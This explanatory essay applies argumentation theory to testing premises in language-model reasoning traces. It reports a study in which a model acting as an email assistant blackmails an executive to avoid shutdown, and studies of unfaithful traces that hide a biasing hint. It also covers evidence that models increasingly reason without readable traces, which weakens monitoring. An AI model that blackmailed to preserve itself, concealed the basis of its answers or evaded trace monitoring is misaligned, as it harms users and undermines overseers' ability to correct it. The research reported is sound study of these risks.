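# Breaking a language model's open-ended reasoning into claims, warrants and inferences that can be tested

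## Reasoning traces, arguments and what it means to test a premise

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before it gives an answer. The model produces text piece by piece, using everything it has written so far as input for the next piece, so the intermediate steps can shape the conclusion. A trace can run to hundreds of steps on a hard problem. Most are in ordinary language, so researchers, auditors and users read traces to find out why a model answered as it did.

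Argumentation theorists study how reasons support conclusions, in courtrooms and newspapers as much as in formal logic. They break a passage into its claims and the reasons for them. The same method could help with a model's reasoning on ethical, strategic and empirical questions, if researchers can change the resulting parts one at a time and see what happens to the answer.

Suppose a town council asks a model whether to close the road outside a primary school to cars. A much shortened trace might read: "Cars injured two children on this road last year. Closing it would remove most of the traffic. The shops will lose some passing trade, but the children's safety matters more. So the council should close the road." Each statement that the text puts forward as true or right is a claim. A claim is a premise when it serves as a reason for another claim, as the injuries do for closing the road.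 The usage is standard: in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation*, an argument is a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. The step from premises to conclusion is the inference. What lets that step go through is a warrant, a general rule that usually goes unstated. Here it is roughly that a council should remove a known danger to children when the cost is modest. (The word comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument has several further parts.)

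A unit is the stretch of text that an analyst treats as one step, and the choice of unit limits what the analyst can test. The sentence about the shops contains two claims that support opposite conclusions, so an analyst who works sentence by sentence cannot change one claim on its own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) divides traces into sentences, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) divides them at blank lines. Many units are not part of an argument. Traces are full of plans, restatements of the question and remarks such as "let me check again", and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, not every group of propositions is an argument.

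### Why open questions are harder to check

A mathematical trace ends in an answer that someone can compare with a key. Developers commonly turn a plain language model into a reasoning model by rewarding it for answers that a program can verify, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) acknowledges that many real-world reasoning tasks are not verifiable. The council has no answer key for its question. Even the empirical part, whether closing the road would cut injuries, can be answered only after the council has acted, and perhaps not then.

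The reasons also combine differently than in a proof, where each line rests on earlier ones and an error undermines whatever depends on it. In the road example, each reason counts separately for or against closing the road. In 1971 the philosopher Carl Wellman gave the name "conduction" to reasoning that draws a conclusion about an individual case, non-conclusively, from premises about that same case. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) sets out the three types Wellman recognised: a single reason in favour, several reasons in favour, and reasons on both sides. Losing a supporting reason can weaken an argument of the last type without defeating it. A new consideration can also defeat the argument even though all its premises are true. A checker who looks only for false lines in the trace may therefore find none even though the recommendation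 is bad.

Hitchcock (2013), in *Appeals to Considerations*, prefers to describe such arguments as citing features of a subject to give it a status, such as an evaluation or a prescription, and holds that weighing pros and cons is only one way of judging whether the conclusion follows. If the road were the only ambulance route to a hospital, that fact might settle the matter without any weighing. The disagreement matters to anyone who edits traces, because removing a reason that is weighed against others should shift the answer by degrees, while removing a decisive one should flip it.

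A trace may also leave its warrants unstated. One reader of the road argument may supply the warrant given above, with its clause about modest cost. Another may supply a stricter one, that a council must protect children whatever the cost. Both fit the text equally well, and they lead to different conclusions only if the cost is high, for example if the shops would lose half their income. A researcher cannot delete a warrant that the model never wrote down, but can change the facts of the case and see which warrant the answers fit, or write a warrant into the trace and see whether the answer changes.

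### Three tests of one premise

"Testing" the premise about the injured children can mean three different things.

Someone can test whether the premise is true by looking at the police record, and can also test whether it supports the conclusion. Suppose both children were hit by school buses, which the closure would still let through. The premise would still be true, but it would no longer count in favour of closing the road. Philosophers call a fact of this kind an undercutter. Any careful reader can run this second test with only the text and some knowledge of the case.

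The remaining test is whether the model's answer depended on the premise, which the text alone can't show. A researcher has to make an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the trace, then let the model continue from there and see whether it still recommends closure. This question belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to establish what produces a model's outputs.

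The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments as abstract objects, as acts of communication and as mental processes of reasoning. Support is a relation within the argument as an abstract object, whereas dependence is a relation within the reasoning process. In a language model, that process is a computation, and the trace is one part of it.

The results can differ in either direction, and there is evidence that they do. Du and colleagues measure how much a step changes the probability that the model ends with the answer it originally gave. (They can also measure the change in the probability of a correct answer, but not on an open question.) In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error and should check. The first of these steps did not change the probability. The second, which led it to a sign error in the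 position of a point, raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

The same authors describe a logically indispensable step that still scores zero. A capable model evaluates a logical expression by working out its parts. Each part is necessary to the result, but the model would reach that result from any point in the trace, so writing down a given part doesn't improve its chances. Their measure compares a step with what the model would have done on average anyway, so a score of zero means "no change from that expectation", not that the model could have done without the content. The same caution applies to their small test on moral judgments, in which they gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 anecdotes whose readers largely agreed that the author had behaved wrongly. Only 58% of the traces had any step that durably moved the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage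 points. In the rest, the model wrote out reasons for its verdict, but none had an effect that large.

Macar and colleagues found that a motive stated in a model's reasoning trace had little effect on its decision. In their scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs the model turns to blackmail, and its trace contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". If the trace is read as an argument, that sentence is an obvious reason for the blackmail. The researchers used resampling, in which the model rewrites the trace many times from a chosen point, to produce versions where the idea never came back. The decision barely changed, and sentences that laid out a plan had more effect on it. The researchers present the self-preservation result as a null finding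 and do not take it to settle whether the model has some drive to preserve itself.

Dependence also differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They selected traces that ended in that option without mentioning the professor, which makes them unfaithful by omission. Then they pasted the opening sentences of those traces under the same questions with the hint removed. The more of the trace they pasted in, the more often the model chose the hinted option. The sentences therefore affected the answer, even though the trace left out the hint that had biased them. So an intervention can show that a written premise affects the answer without showing that the trace is complete.

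Researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method in which the experimenter changes the factors in the question that a trace presents as decisive, then checks whether the model's new answer is the one its stated reasoning implies. In the council example, the experimenter would rewrite the question so that no child had been hurt.

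### Measures of agreement, accuracy and effect

Before anyone can change a premise, someone has to find it, and two people may not find the same ones. Suppose two annotators each read 100 sentences and each mark 20 as premises. They agree on 12 of those, and they agree that 72 sentences are not premises, which makes 84% agreement. Much of that is luck, since most sentences are not premises and two people marking at random would often coincide. Random marking at these rates would give 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

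κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but measures disagreement. It divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.16 and the chance disagreement, calculated from all 200 labels pooled, is about 0.32, so alpha is also about 0.50. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, allows missing labels and can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, recommends an alpha of at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and accepts values as low as 0.667 for tentative ones.

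F1 measures how well a program reproduces labels that researchers take as correct. Suppose the first annotator's 20 premises are the standard, and a program marks 30 sentences, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of its marks that are right, is 15/30 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of the 20 premises that it found, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a program that marked all 100 sentences would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of only 0.33.

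The second annotator, scored in the same way, has a precision and recall of 12/20 each, which gives an F1 of 0.60, the same as the program's. An F1 that looks mediocre may be about as good as a second human reader's, so it means little without the agreement figure.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution of answers lies from another. Researchers use it for the test of dependence. Suppose that with the premise about the injuries in place the model recommends closing the road in 80 runs out of 100, and without it in 50. For each possible answer, take its share without the premise, multiply by the logarithm of that share divided by the share with the premise, and add up the results:

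0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.22

The value is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions changes the result (to about 0.19 here), so values are comparable only if they were calculated in the same direction. For the sentences about survival in the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues report values of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. In a two-way choice like the road, a fall from 80% to 78% or 77% would give values of about that size. A single comparison of 100 runs with 100 others could not distinguish such a fall from noise.

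KL divergence measures how much a premise changes the model's answers, but not in which direction. If the model had recommended closure in only 20 runs with the premise and 50 without it, the figure would again be 0.22, even though the premise would have pushed the model away from closure instead of towards it. Du and colleagues raise this objection, and add that shifts in probability among irrelevant answers can inflate the number. For a yes-or-no decision, the signed difference in percentage points is often more informative.

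### How much visible reasoning reveals at the end of 2026

A trace's value as evidence depends on how much of the reasoning the model does in writing, and that is changing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of researchers from AI companies and institutes, argued that reading traces gives overseers a valuable but imperfect and possibly fragile view of a model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (late 2025) reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

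A year later, on 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It reports that several of the properties on which oversight relies are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". According to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models it had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better than older ones at following instructions about what their reasoning should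 contain, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tracks how well models reason without a trace and how far they can control what a trace contains. Reasoning without a trace improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Control over the trace can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for what a reader can learn from a trace, but they expect traces to become less revealing as models become more capable.

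The more a model can settle without writing, the less a reader can assume that a sensible-looking premise affected the conclusion, and the more reason there is to test the premise by intervening on it. But a null result also becomes harder to interpret. If the council's model recommends closure with or without the sentence about the injured children, the injuries may have played no part, or the model may have taken them into account from the question alone.

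## What argumentation theory says an argument is made of

Argumentation theorists take a passage apart in several ways, and each way gives a researcher different parts to change. A short invented trace is enough to compare them. Suppose a city asks a model whether to make flu vaccination compulsory for care-home staff, and the model writes:

> Care-home residents often die of flu. Vaccinated staff pass on less flu. So a mandate would save lives. Fewer staff would be off sick. Staff may refuse treatment, but they can work elsewhere. The city should adopt the mandate.

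### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin attacked the idea that every serious argument is a proof like those in Euclid's geometry. He began instead with a person who asserts something and a challenger who wants a justification. Each part of the argument answers a question the challenger could ask. The table lists the six parts as given by Verheij (2009) in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, with Toulmin's own example, about a man called Harry, next to the care-home trace.

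| Part | Challenger's question | Harry | Care-home trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What are you asserting? | Harry is a British subject | The city should adopt the mandate |
| Data | What have you got to go on? | Harry was born in Bermuda | A mandate would save lives; fewer staff would be off sick |
| Warrant | How do you get there? | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Missing |
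| Backing | Why does the warrant hold? | The nationality laws | Missing |
| Qualifier | How strong is the step? | "Presumably" | Missing |
| Rebuttal | When would the warrant not apply? | His parents were aliens, or he became an American | Staff may refuse treatment |

Data are premises, and the claim of one argument can be the data of the next. The first two sentences of the trace support "A mandate would save lives", which in turn supports the recommendation. Some critics object that Toulmin's layout cannot represent chains like this. Verheij points out that a later formal version of the same ideas, by the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, handles them naturally.

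In the sentence about refusing treatment, "staff may refuse treatment" is a possible exception and "they can work elsewhere" is a reply to it. Toulmin noticed the same difference in Harry's case. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British, whereas the fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one way of defeating that presumption. Likewise, the fact that care staff can find other jobs is not a reason to vaccinate them. An analyst who labels the reply as one more reason in favour will expect its removal to weaken the case a little. On Toulmin's layout, removing it leaves the objection unanswered, and how much that weakens the case depends on how seriously one takes the objection.

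### The unstated warrant

Like the argument about the school road, this one leaves its warrant unstated. One analyst might supply this warrant: "A city should adopt a health measure that saves lives among people in care, provided that those it burdens have a reasonable way out." Another might write: "A city should require of care workers any treatment that saves more lives than it takes." Either warrant supports the step from the evidence to the claim. But if the city runs every care home within commuting distance, only the second still does, because staff who refuse the treatment have no reasonable way out. The first warrant also covers a smoking ban in nursing homes, which the second does not, because it is limited to medical treatment of care workers.

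In *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002), a defence of Toulmin's concept, Hitchcock argues that there need not be one right answer about what an argument assumes. His example is the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant could be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than some other legal thing should be. A third possible warrant applies to marijuana alone. Each generalises different words of the argument, and nothing in the text supports choosing one over the others. Hitchcock concludes that an analyst should ask whether there is a justified warrant that would license the step.

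Hitchcock also insists that a warrant is not a hidden premise. Analysts who look for a hidden premise usually want one that makes the argument formally valid, so that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. The weakest premise that does this is that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. In the care-home case it amounts to "if the mandate would save lives and keep staff at work, the city should adopt it". Anyone who offers the argument already accepts that, so writing it down adds nothing. A warrant is general enough to apply to other cities and treatments, so an analyst can check it against cases where the answer is clearer.

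The earlier step, to "a mandate would save lives", has a different kind of gap. It holds only if a mandate would get more staff vaccinated, which is a fact about this city and not a general rule. Many analysts would call this an unstated premise. Hitchcock would consider it when asking whether the step has a reliable warrant, since a rule that leads from "vaccinated staff pass on less flu" to "a mandate would save lives" is unreliable wherever everyone is already vaccinated. Both approaches identify the same weakness. Nussbaum, Dove and Putney (2023) observe in *Bridging dialogic pedagogy and argumentation theory through critical questions* that everyday arguments tend to contain implicit premises, and that uncovering them often takes dialogue.

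Other theorists doubt that anyone can reliably tell a warrant from data outside Toulmin's own examples. Van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger made this objection in 1984 by reversing the roles in Harry's case. The speaker is asked what she has to go on, and she replies that a man born in Bermuda is a British subject. She is then asked how she gets from there to her claim, and she replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. The general rule is now the data and the particular fact is the warrant, so an analyst can't tell them apart by looking for general statements.

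Hitchcock's reply is that the example is unrealistic, and he tested the objection on real texts. He drew 50 arguments at random from the English-language monographs in a university library and looked for the warrant in each. In 49 he had no difficulty separating it from the stated grounds. The exception was a religious dialogue from the early eighteenth century, in which the claim and its support had no content in common. This is decent evidence that the distinction works outside Toulmin's book, but Hitchcock was the only judge and the texts were scholarly. It doesn't show that two analysts would write down the same warrant, and by his own argument they often would not. (How often people agree when they take arguments apart is an empirical matter, and researchers have measured it.)

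A more radical criticism is that texts do not contain warrants at all. *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* argues that it is wrong even to apply the distinction between data, warrant and backing to a written argument. Hitchcock concedes that a warrant generally has no place in a diagram of the argument and belongs to the later work of evaluating it. He also proposes treating whatever a text explicitly offers in support as a premise, unless something in the text marks it as a rule. His example of such a mark is a remark added after the conclusion. Someone says, "You look very tired, so I think you should put off the house-cleaning", and then adds, "You shouldn't exert yourself when you are tired."

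This default is convenient for testing a trace because a researcher can delete or reverse a general statement the model wrote down, just as they can any other unit.

### Linked and convergent premises

Toulmin's layout puts all the data in one box, although reasons combine in different ways. Most argument diagrams now use a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Thomas introduced in 1977 between linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, and convergent premises, which each support it alone.

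The first two sentences of the trace are linked, meaning that each needs the other to support the conclusion. The fact that residents often die of flu is a reason to vaccinate staff only if vaccinated staff pass on less flu, and passing on less flu would save few lives if flu were harmless to residents. The two benefits of the mandate are convergent, meaning that each supports it independently. Someone who did not believe that the mandate would save lives could still favour it because it keeps staff at work.

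The distinction affects how many sentences a researcher has to change at once. If two premises are linked, removing either should weaken the argument as much as removing both. If they are convergent, removing one leaves the support of the other. Suppose a model would recommend the mandate for either benefit alone. Deleting only the sentence about lives, or only the one about sick leave, would not change its answer. It would be wrong to conclude that neither sentence mattered, because deleting both together would change the answer.

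The trace doesn't make clear which structure it has. "Fewer staff would be off sick" comes directly after "So a mandate would save lives", with no connecting word. It could be a second benefit, or a further reason why lives would be saved, since understaffed homes are more dangerous. On the second reading, saving lives is the only benefit given for the recommendation, so removing it would leave the recommendation with no support.

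### Walton's schemes and their critical questions

Toulmin's warrants can be about anything, so they give an analyst little guidance on where a particular argument is likely to be weak. Argumentation schemes are more specific. Godden and Walton (2007) describe them as stereotypical patterns of defeasible reasoning, meaning reasoning that is acceptable until an exception turns up. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and it is then up to an objector to challenge it. In 1996, Walton published a list of twenty-six schemes, each with a set of critical questions. The schemes include arguments from expert opinion, analogy, precedent and sign, as well as several kinds of slippery slope.

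The care-home trace is mainly an argument from consequences. The version for good consequences, which Walton restates in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, has one premise:

- Premise: if someone does A, good consequences will plausibly follow.
- Conclusion: A is the thing to do.

The negative version replaces "good" with "bad" and concludes against A. Three critical questions go with both:

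1. How likely is it that the consequences will follow?
2. What evidence is there that they will?
3. Are there consequences of the opposite value that also count?

Both sides of a dispute can use the pattern. Walton quotes an example from Aristotle's *Rhetoric* in which one side argues that we should be educated because education makes people wise, and the other argues that we should not because it makes others envy the educated.

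The questions reveal several gaps in the trace. It contains no estimate of how many lives a mandate would save, which is needed to answer the question about likelihood. Its first two sentences give some evidence that a mandate would save lives, but the trace gives none for the drop in sick leave. The question about opposite consequences reveals a problem with the half-sentence that answers the objection about refusal. If staff who refuse vaccination do go and work elsewhere, the care homes lose them, which counts directly against the claimed gain in staffing.

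The objection doesn't fit the scheme, because it appeals to a right that conflicts with the mandate, the right of staff to refuse treatment, rather than to a consequence of the mandate. Walton's schemes for arguments from values also fit poorly. In those schemes, a value someone holds is a reason to keep or give up a goal, but the doubt in the trace is about the means of protecting residents, not the goal. *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (Lumer, 2022) describes Walton's method as inductive, in that he and his co-authors collected groups of similar arguments and abstracted a scheme from each. Gaps are to be expected in a list made this way, because the method doesn't guarantee that a new argument will fit an existing scheme.

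The schemes also overlap. The trace fits what Walton calls practical reasoning equally well: I have a goal, this action is a means to it, so I ought to do it. That scheme's five critical questions cover conflicting goals, alternative means, which means is most efficient, whether the action is possible, and what other consequences it has. An analyst who chooses practical reasoning will ask whether the city could protect residents in some other way, perhaps by vaccinating the residents themselves. The three questions for argument from consequences do not include this one. Walton acknowledges the overlap and leaves the exact relation between these schemes to future research.

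Overlap between the two schemes is a small problem for a researcher who wants ideas for edits, because they can use both schemes and ask all eight questions. It is a larger problem for anyone who wants to label traces and count the labels, because two careful annotators can assign different schemes to the same passage.

In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, Lumer praises the richness of Walton's lists but objects that many schemes are fallacious if the purpose of argument is to arrive at true beliefs. Walton's approach already allows for this, because a scheme gives only provisional support, and an argument loses that support if its proponent can't answer the scheme's critical questions. This meets the objection only if the questions cover everything that can go wrong, which is hard to establish for an open-ended list. The objection matters less when the aim is to describe a model's reasoning,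 because a model may well argue badly, and a template for a common bad argument helps an analyst recognise it.

### Three ways to attack an argument

The philosopher John Pollock studied the same kind of reasoning by asking how new information defeats a reason. In the definitions Verheij quotes, if P is a reason to believe Q, then R is a defeater when it is consistent with P but P and R together are not a reason to believe Q. A rebutting defeater is also a reason to believe that Q is false. An undercutting defeater, like the school buses in the road example, attacks only the connection between P and Q. It is a reason to deny that P would be true only if Q were true.

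*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) illustrates the difference between rebutting and undercutting defeaters with a robbery in Holland Park, London, in which John is the suspect. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam that morning, which is a reason to believe that John was in Amsterdam. A report that someone saw John in Holland Park at about the same time is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe that he wasn't in Amsterdam. The fact that Jan is John's friend, and so has a motive to lie, is an undercutting defeater. It means that Jan might have told the same story whether or not it was true, but it isn't evidence that John was in London.

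ASPIC+ is a framework that grew out of a European research project of 2004 to 2007, and computer scientists use it to specify formal systems of argument. Its arguments chain together two kinds of rule. With a strict rule, true premises guarantee the conclusion, as in a mathematical proof. With a defeasible rule, they only create a presumption. The framework includes Pollock's two kinds of defeat and adds an attack on premises. For two arguments A and B:

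- A *undermines* B if A concludes that one of B's uncertain premises is false.
- A *rebuts* B if A concludes the opposite of something that B infers by a defeasible rule.
- A *undercuts* B if A concludes that a defeasible rule in B does not apply. The framework gives each such rule *r* a name, *n*(*r*), which means "*r* applies here", and an undercutter is an argument for ¬*n*(*r*), the negation of that statement.

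In the story, proof that Jan never mentioned Amsterdam would undermine the argument. Strict steps cannot be rebutted or undercut, because anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid deduction has to reject one of its premises. Almost every step in a trace about policy is defeasible, so all three attacks are usually possible.

Undermining and rebutting work only if the attacking argument is not weaker than the part it attacks, while undercutting works regardless of strength. A program can calculate which arguments remain acceptable after all the attacks, but it needs their relative strengths as input, and on moral questions those are often what people disagree about.

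In *Computational Argumentation*, Prakken (2025) describes two people who disagree about whether a newspaper may report a politician's illness. One appeals to the principle that publishing information about someone's private life requires that person's consent. The other replies that the politician is a cabinet minister, that the disease might affect the minister's work, and that newspapers may publish anything of public significance. Each accepts the other's principle, so neither argument defeats the other. The first speaker then gives an argument about which argument is stronger, saying that privacy takes priority *in this case* because the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work. "They can work elsewhere" can be read similarly: staff do have a right to refuse, but residents' lives take priority when refusing only means changing jobs.

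Some logicians would do without undercutting by giving each argument a hidden premise that nothing unusual is going on, and treating an exception as an attack on that premise. Modgil and Prakken object to this, partly because people do jump to conclusions that they later withdraw, and partly because the translation can give strange results. Prakken's example is the rule that men usually have no beard. If this were an ordinary conditional of classical logic, it would follow that anyone with a beard is usually not a man. Keeping undercutting separate also has a practical advantage for work on traces, because the hidden premise is not in the text, so a researcher has nothing to delete and must add a sentence instead.

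Toulmin's "rebuttal" is a looser term than Pollock's. Verheij finds that it could refer to an attack on any of five things: the data, the claim, the warrant, the link from these data to this claim, or the application of the warrant to the case. Pollock calls the last of these undercutting. Distinguishing it from an attack on the warrant itself is useful on ethical questions. Someone who objects to the care-home recommendation by saying "Nobody should have to accept medical treatment to keep a job" rejects the rule behind it in every case, while someone who says "These staff never meet residents" argues only that the rule doesn't apply to these staff.

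### A different edit for each attack

Each kind of attack corresponds to a different change in the trace. The examples below all concern the step that concludes "a mandate would save lives".

| Attack | New sentence | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | "Vaccinated staff pass on as much flu as other staff." | Put it in place of the second sentence |
| Undercutting | "Nobody has checked whether any staff are still unvaccinated." | Keep both premises and insert it before the conclusion |
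| Rebutting | "In three similar cities, a mandate did not reduce deaths." | Keep both premises and add it as evidence for the opposite conclusion |

Deleting a premise from a trace does not necessarily undermine it. If a researcher deletes "Vaccinated staff pass on less flu", the model may still have learned the claim in training and may supply it again. Replacing the claim with its opposite is a stronger test, but the trace then contains a sentence that the model might never have written.

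It is hard to write an undercutter that doesn't also rebut. The obvious candidate here, "Nearly all staff are vaccinated already", leaves both premises true and breaks the step from them to the conclusion, but it is also a reason to think that a mandate would save few lives. The sentence in the table is more artificial because it has to remove the reason to think that the mandate would succeed without giving any reason to think that it would fail. It should leave a careful reader unsure whether the mandate would save lives, whereas the evidence from the three cities should make the same reader doubt that it would.

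Prakken uses the same classification to sort critical questions. In the scheme for relying on someone in a position to know, asking whether the person was in that position, or whether they made the assertion, points to an undermining attack. Asking whether the person is honest points to an undercutter. Walton's three questions for argument from consequences can be sorted the same way. The questions about likelihood and evidence challenge the premise, and the question about opposite consequences leads to a rebuttal. None of the three leads to an undercutter, though the question about alternatives, from practical reasoning, comes closer. If vaccinating residents would save the same lives at less cost, the mandate would still save lives, but that is no longer much of a reason to choose it.

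No single edit in the table should reverse the recommendation. The edits all concern saving lives, and if the drop in sick leave is a separate benefit, it still supports the mandate. To remove all the support in the text, a researcher has to attack either both benefits or the final step from benefits to "should".

### Support is not causation

These theories deliberately describe what supports a claim rather than how someone came to believe it. Verheij recounts how Toulmin compared several views of logic, including one that treats it as a kind of psychology, which generalises about how people think. Toulmin preferred to model logic on jurisprudence and ask how good a case someone can make for a claim. A court can examine that case without knowing how the person arguing for the claim reached it. Hitchcock makes the same distinction for arguers who are not there to answer questions. The analyst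 then has to ask "How might you get there?" instead of "How do you get there?"

Some work in the tradition is closer to psychology. Pollock wanted to build an artificial reasoner, and his rules for perception and memory are part of an account of how people acquire knowledge. Prakken notes that some researchers treat defeasible rules as principles of human cognition. Even so, a diagram of the care-home argument would be equally correct if the model had chosen the mandate before it started writing.

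An analyst can still use the theory to predict how a reasoner who relied on the written argument would respond to each edit. Suppose the analyst inserts the undercutter about unchecked vaccination records and the model recommends the mandate anyway. The written reasons may have had no influence, or the model may have relied on the drop in sick leave, which the edit did not touch, or on a warrant that favours precaution when the facts are uncertain. Attacking the claim about sick leave as well, or writing the rival warrant into the trace, would help to distinguish these explanations.

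A change in the answer is ambiguous too. The model may change its answer because the step to saving lives no longer holds, or because any sentence that begins "Nobody has checked" makes it more cautious. To separate these explanations, a researcher can compare the undercutter's effect with that of a sentence that has the same form but no bearing on the argument, such as "Nobody has checked whether the boilers are still under guarantee".

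## How far people agree when they take arguments apart

Every edit to the care-home trace depended on someone first deciding which sentences were premises and what each one supported. Researchers in argument mining, the automatic extraction of arguments from text, have measured how often people agree on these decisions. They also score their programs against human labels.

### Student essays

Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, collected 402 essays that students had posted on an online forum for feedback. Three annotators independently labelled 80 of them using a 31-page manual. They marked each essay's major claim (the author's overall position), the claims for or against that position, and the premises for or against each claim. One of the three labelled the other 322 alone.

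| Label | Raw agreement, by sentence | Fleiss' kappa, by sentence | Unitized alpha, by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major claim | 97.9% | 0.877 | 0.810 |
| Claim | 88.9% | 0.635 | 0.524 |
| Premise | 91.6% | 0.833 | 0.824 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. Unitized alpha is a version of Krippendorff's alpha for annotators who choose where each stretch of text begins and ends, so disagreement about boundaries lowers the score.

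Agreement was worst on claims. When one annotator found a claim in a sentence, another found one there only 52% of the time, and found a premise 31% of the time. The care-home trace shows how annotators can come to disagree. Under these rules, "a mandate would save lives" is a claim and the two sentences before it are premises. "Fewer staff would be off sick" is a claim if it is a separate benefit and a premise otherwise. Two annotators who label it differently disagree about which conclusion it supports.

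Annotators also confused claims with premises in *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a study of Swiss voting brochures with parallel versions in several languages. This distinction caused the most disagreement in every language. French and German annotators agreed with each other about as well as annotators working in one language did, with alphas of 0.63 to 0.74.

People who agree that a sentence is a claim may still disagree about what it asserts. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators' agreement on whether sentences from scientific papers were claims had an alpha of 0.80, though this was measured on only 60 sentences. When annotators divided the claims into subject, predicate and object, alpha was 0.64 for subjects, 0.65 for objects and 0.46 for predicates. In "vaccinated staff pass on less flu", the predicate is roughly "pass on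 less", the part a researcher has to reverse to undermine the claim.

Stab and Gurevych's annotators also linked each premise to the statement it supports or attacks. Across 4,922 possible pairs of statements, kappa was 0.708 for support and 0.737 for attack. Raw agreement on attacks was 99.6%, but annotators marked an attack in only 0.9% of pairs, so they mostly agreed that there was no attack. When one annotator drew a support link, another drew the same link 61% of the time and no link the rest of the time. Agreement on what a premise supports fell in paragraphs with several claims or chains of premises, where a researcher most needs a diagram before editing anything.

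In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure*, Stahl, Michel and colleagues (2024) found that annotators agreed more about the parts of an argument than about the links between them. Their corpus contains 1,320 German essays by fifth- and ninth-graders, and three specialists in language education independently labelled 120 of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81 for components such as theses, claims and premises, but 0.58 for the relations between them. By Krippendorff's thresholds, the first figure is high enough for firm conclusions and the second is too low even for tentative ones. The comparison included only stretches of text that at least two annotators had marked in nearly the same place, which made it easier. Stahl and colleagues attribute the lower figure to disagreements about components carrying over into the relations.

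Agreement on the essays is also high partly because Stab and Gurevych allowed each premise only one target and did not ask annotators to separate linked from convergent premises. They left out that distinction on the grounds that theorists still dispute it and a later analysis can add it. Without it, a researcher can't tell from their labels whether to delete two premises together or one at a time.

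### Web discussions and the missing warrant

Students usually state a position in their essays and then defend it, but people arguing on the web often do neither. *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) studied online writing about controversies in education, such as homeschooling and prayer in schools. Three annotators first sorted 990 comments and forum posts by whether they tried to persuade anyone about the topic. About half did, but even on this question, agreement between the annotators reached a kappa of only 0.59.

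The researchers then tried Toulmin's six parts on 40 of the persuasive texts. They dropped the qualifier because writers did not say how strongly their reasons supported their claims, and the warrant because it was "almost never stated". The point about warrants is an observation from a small pilot rather than a count, but Toulmin expected it.

With no warrant to back up, they redefined backing as additional evidence, such as personal experience, that lends credibility to the whole argument. They also added a part called refutation, the writer's reply to an objection. Their reduced model therefore has five parts: claim, premise, backing, rebuttal and refutation. An annotator could also write in a claim that the author had left unstated, and 48% of the claims turned out to be of this kind. (That should be a smaller problem in a reasoning trace, which normally leads to an explicit answer.)

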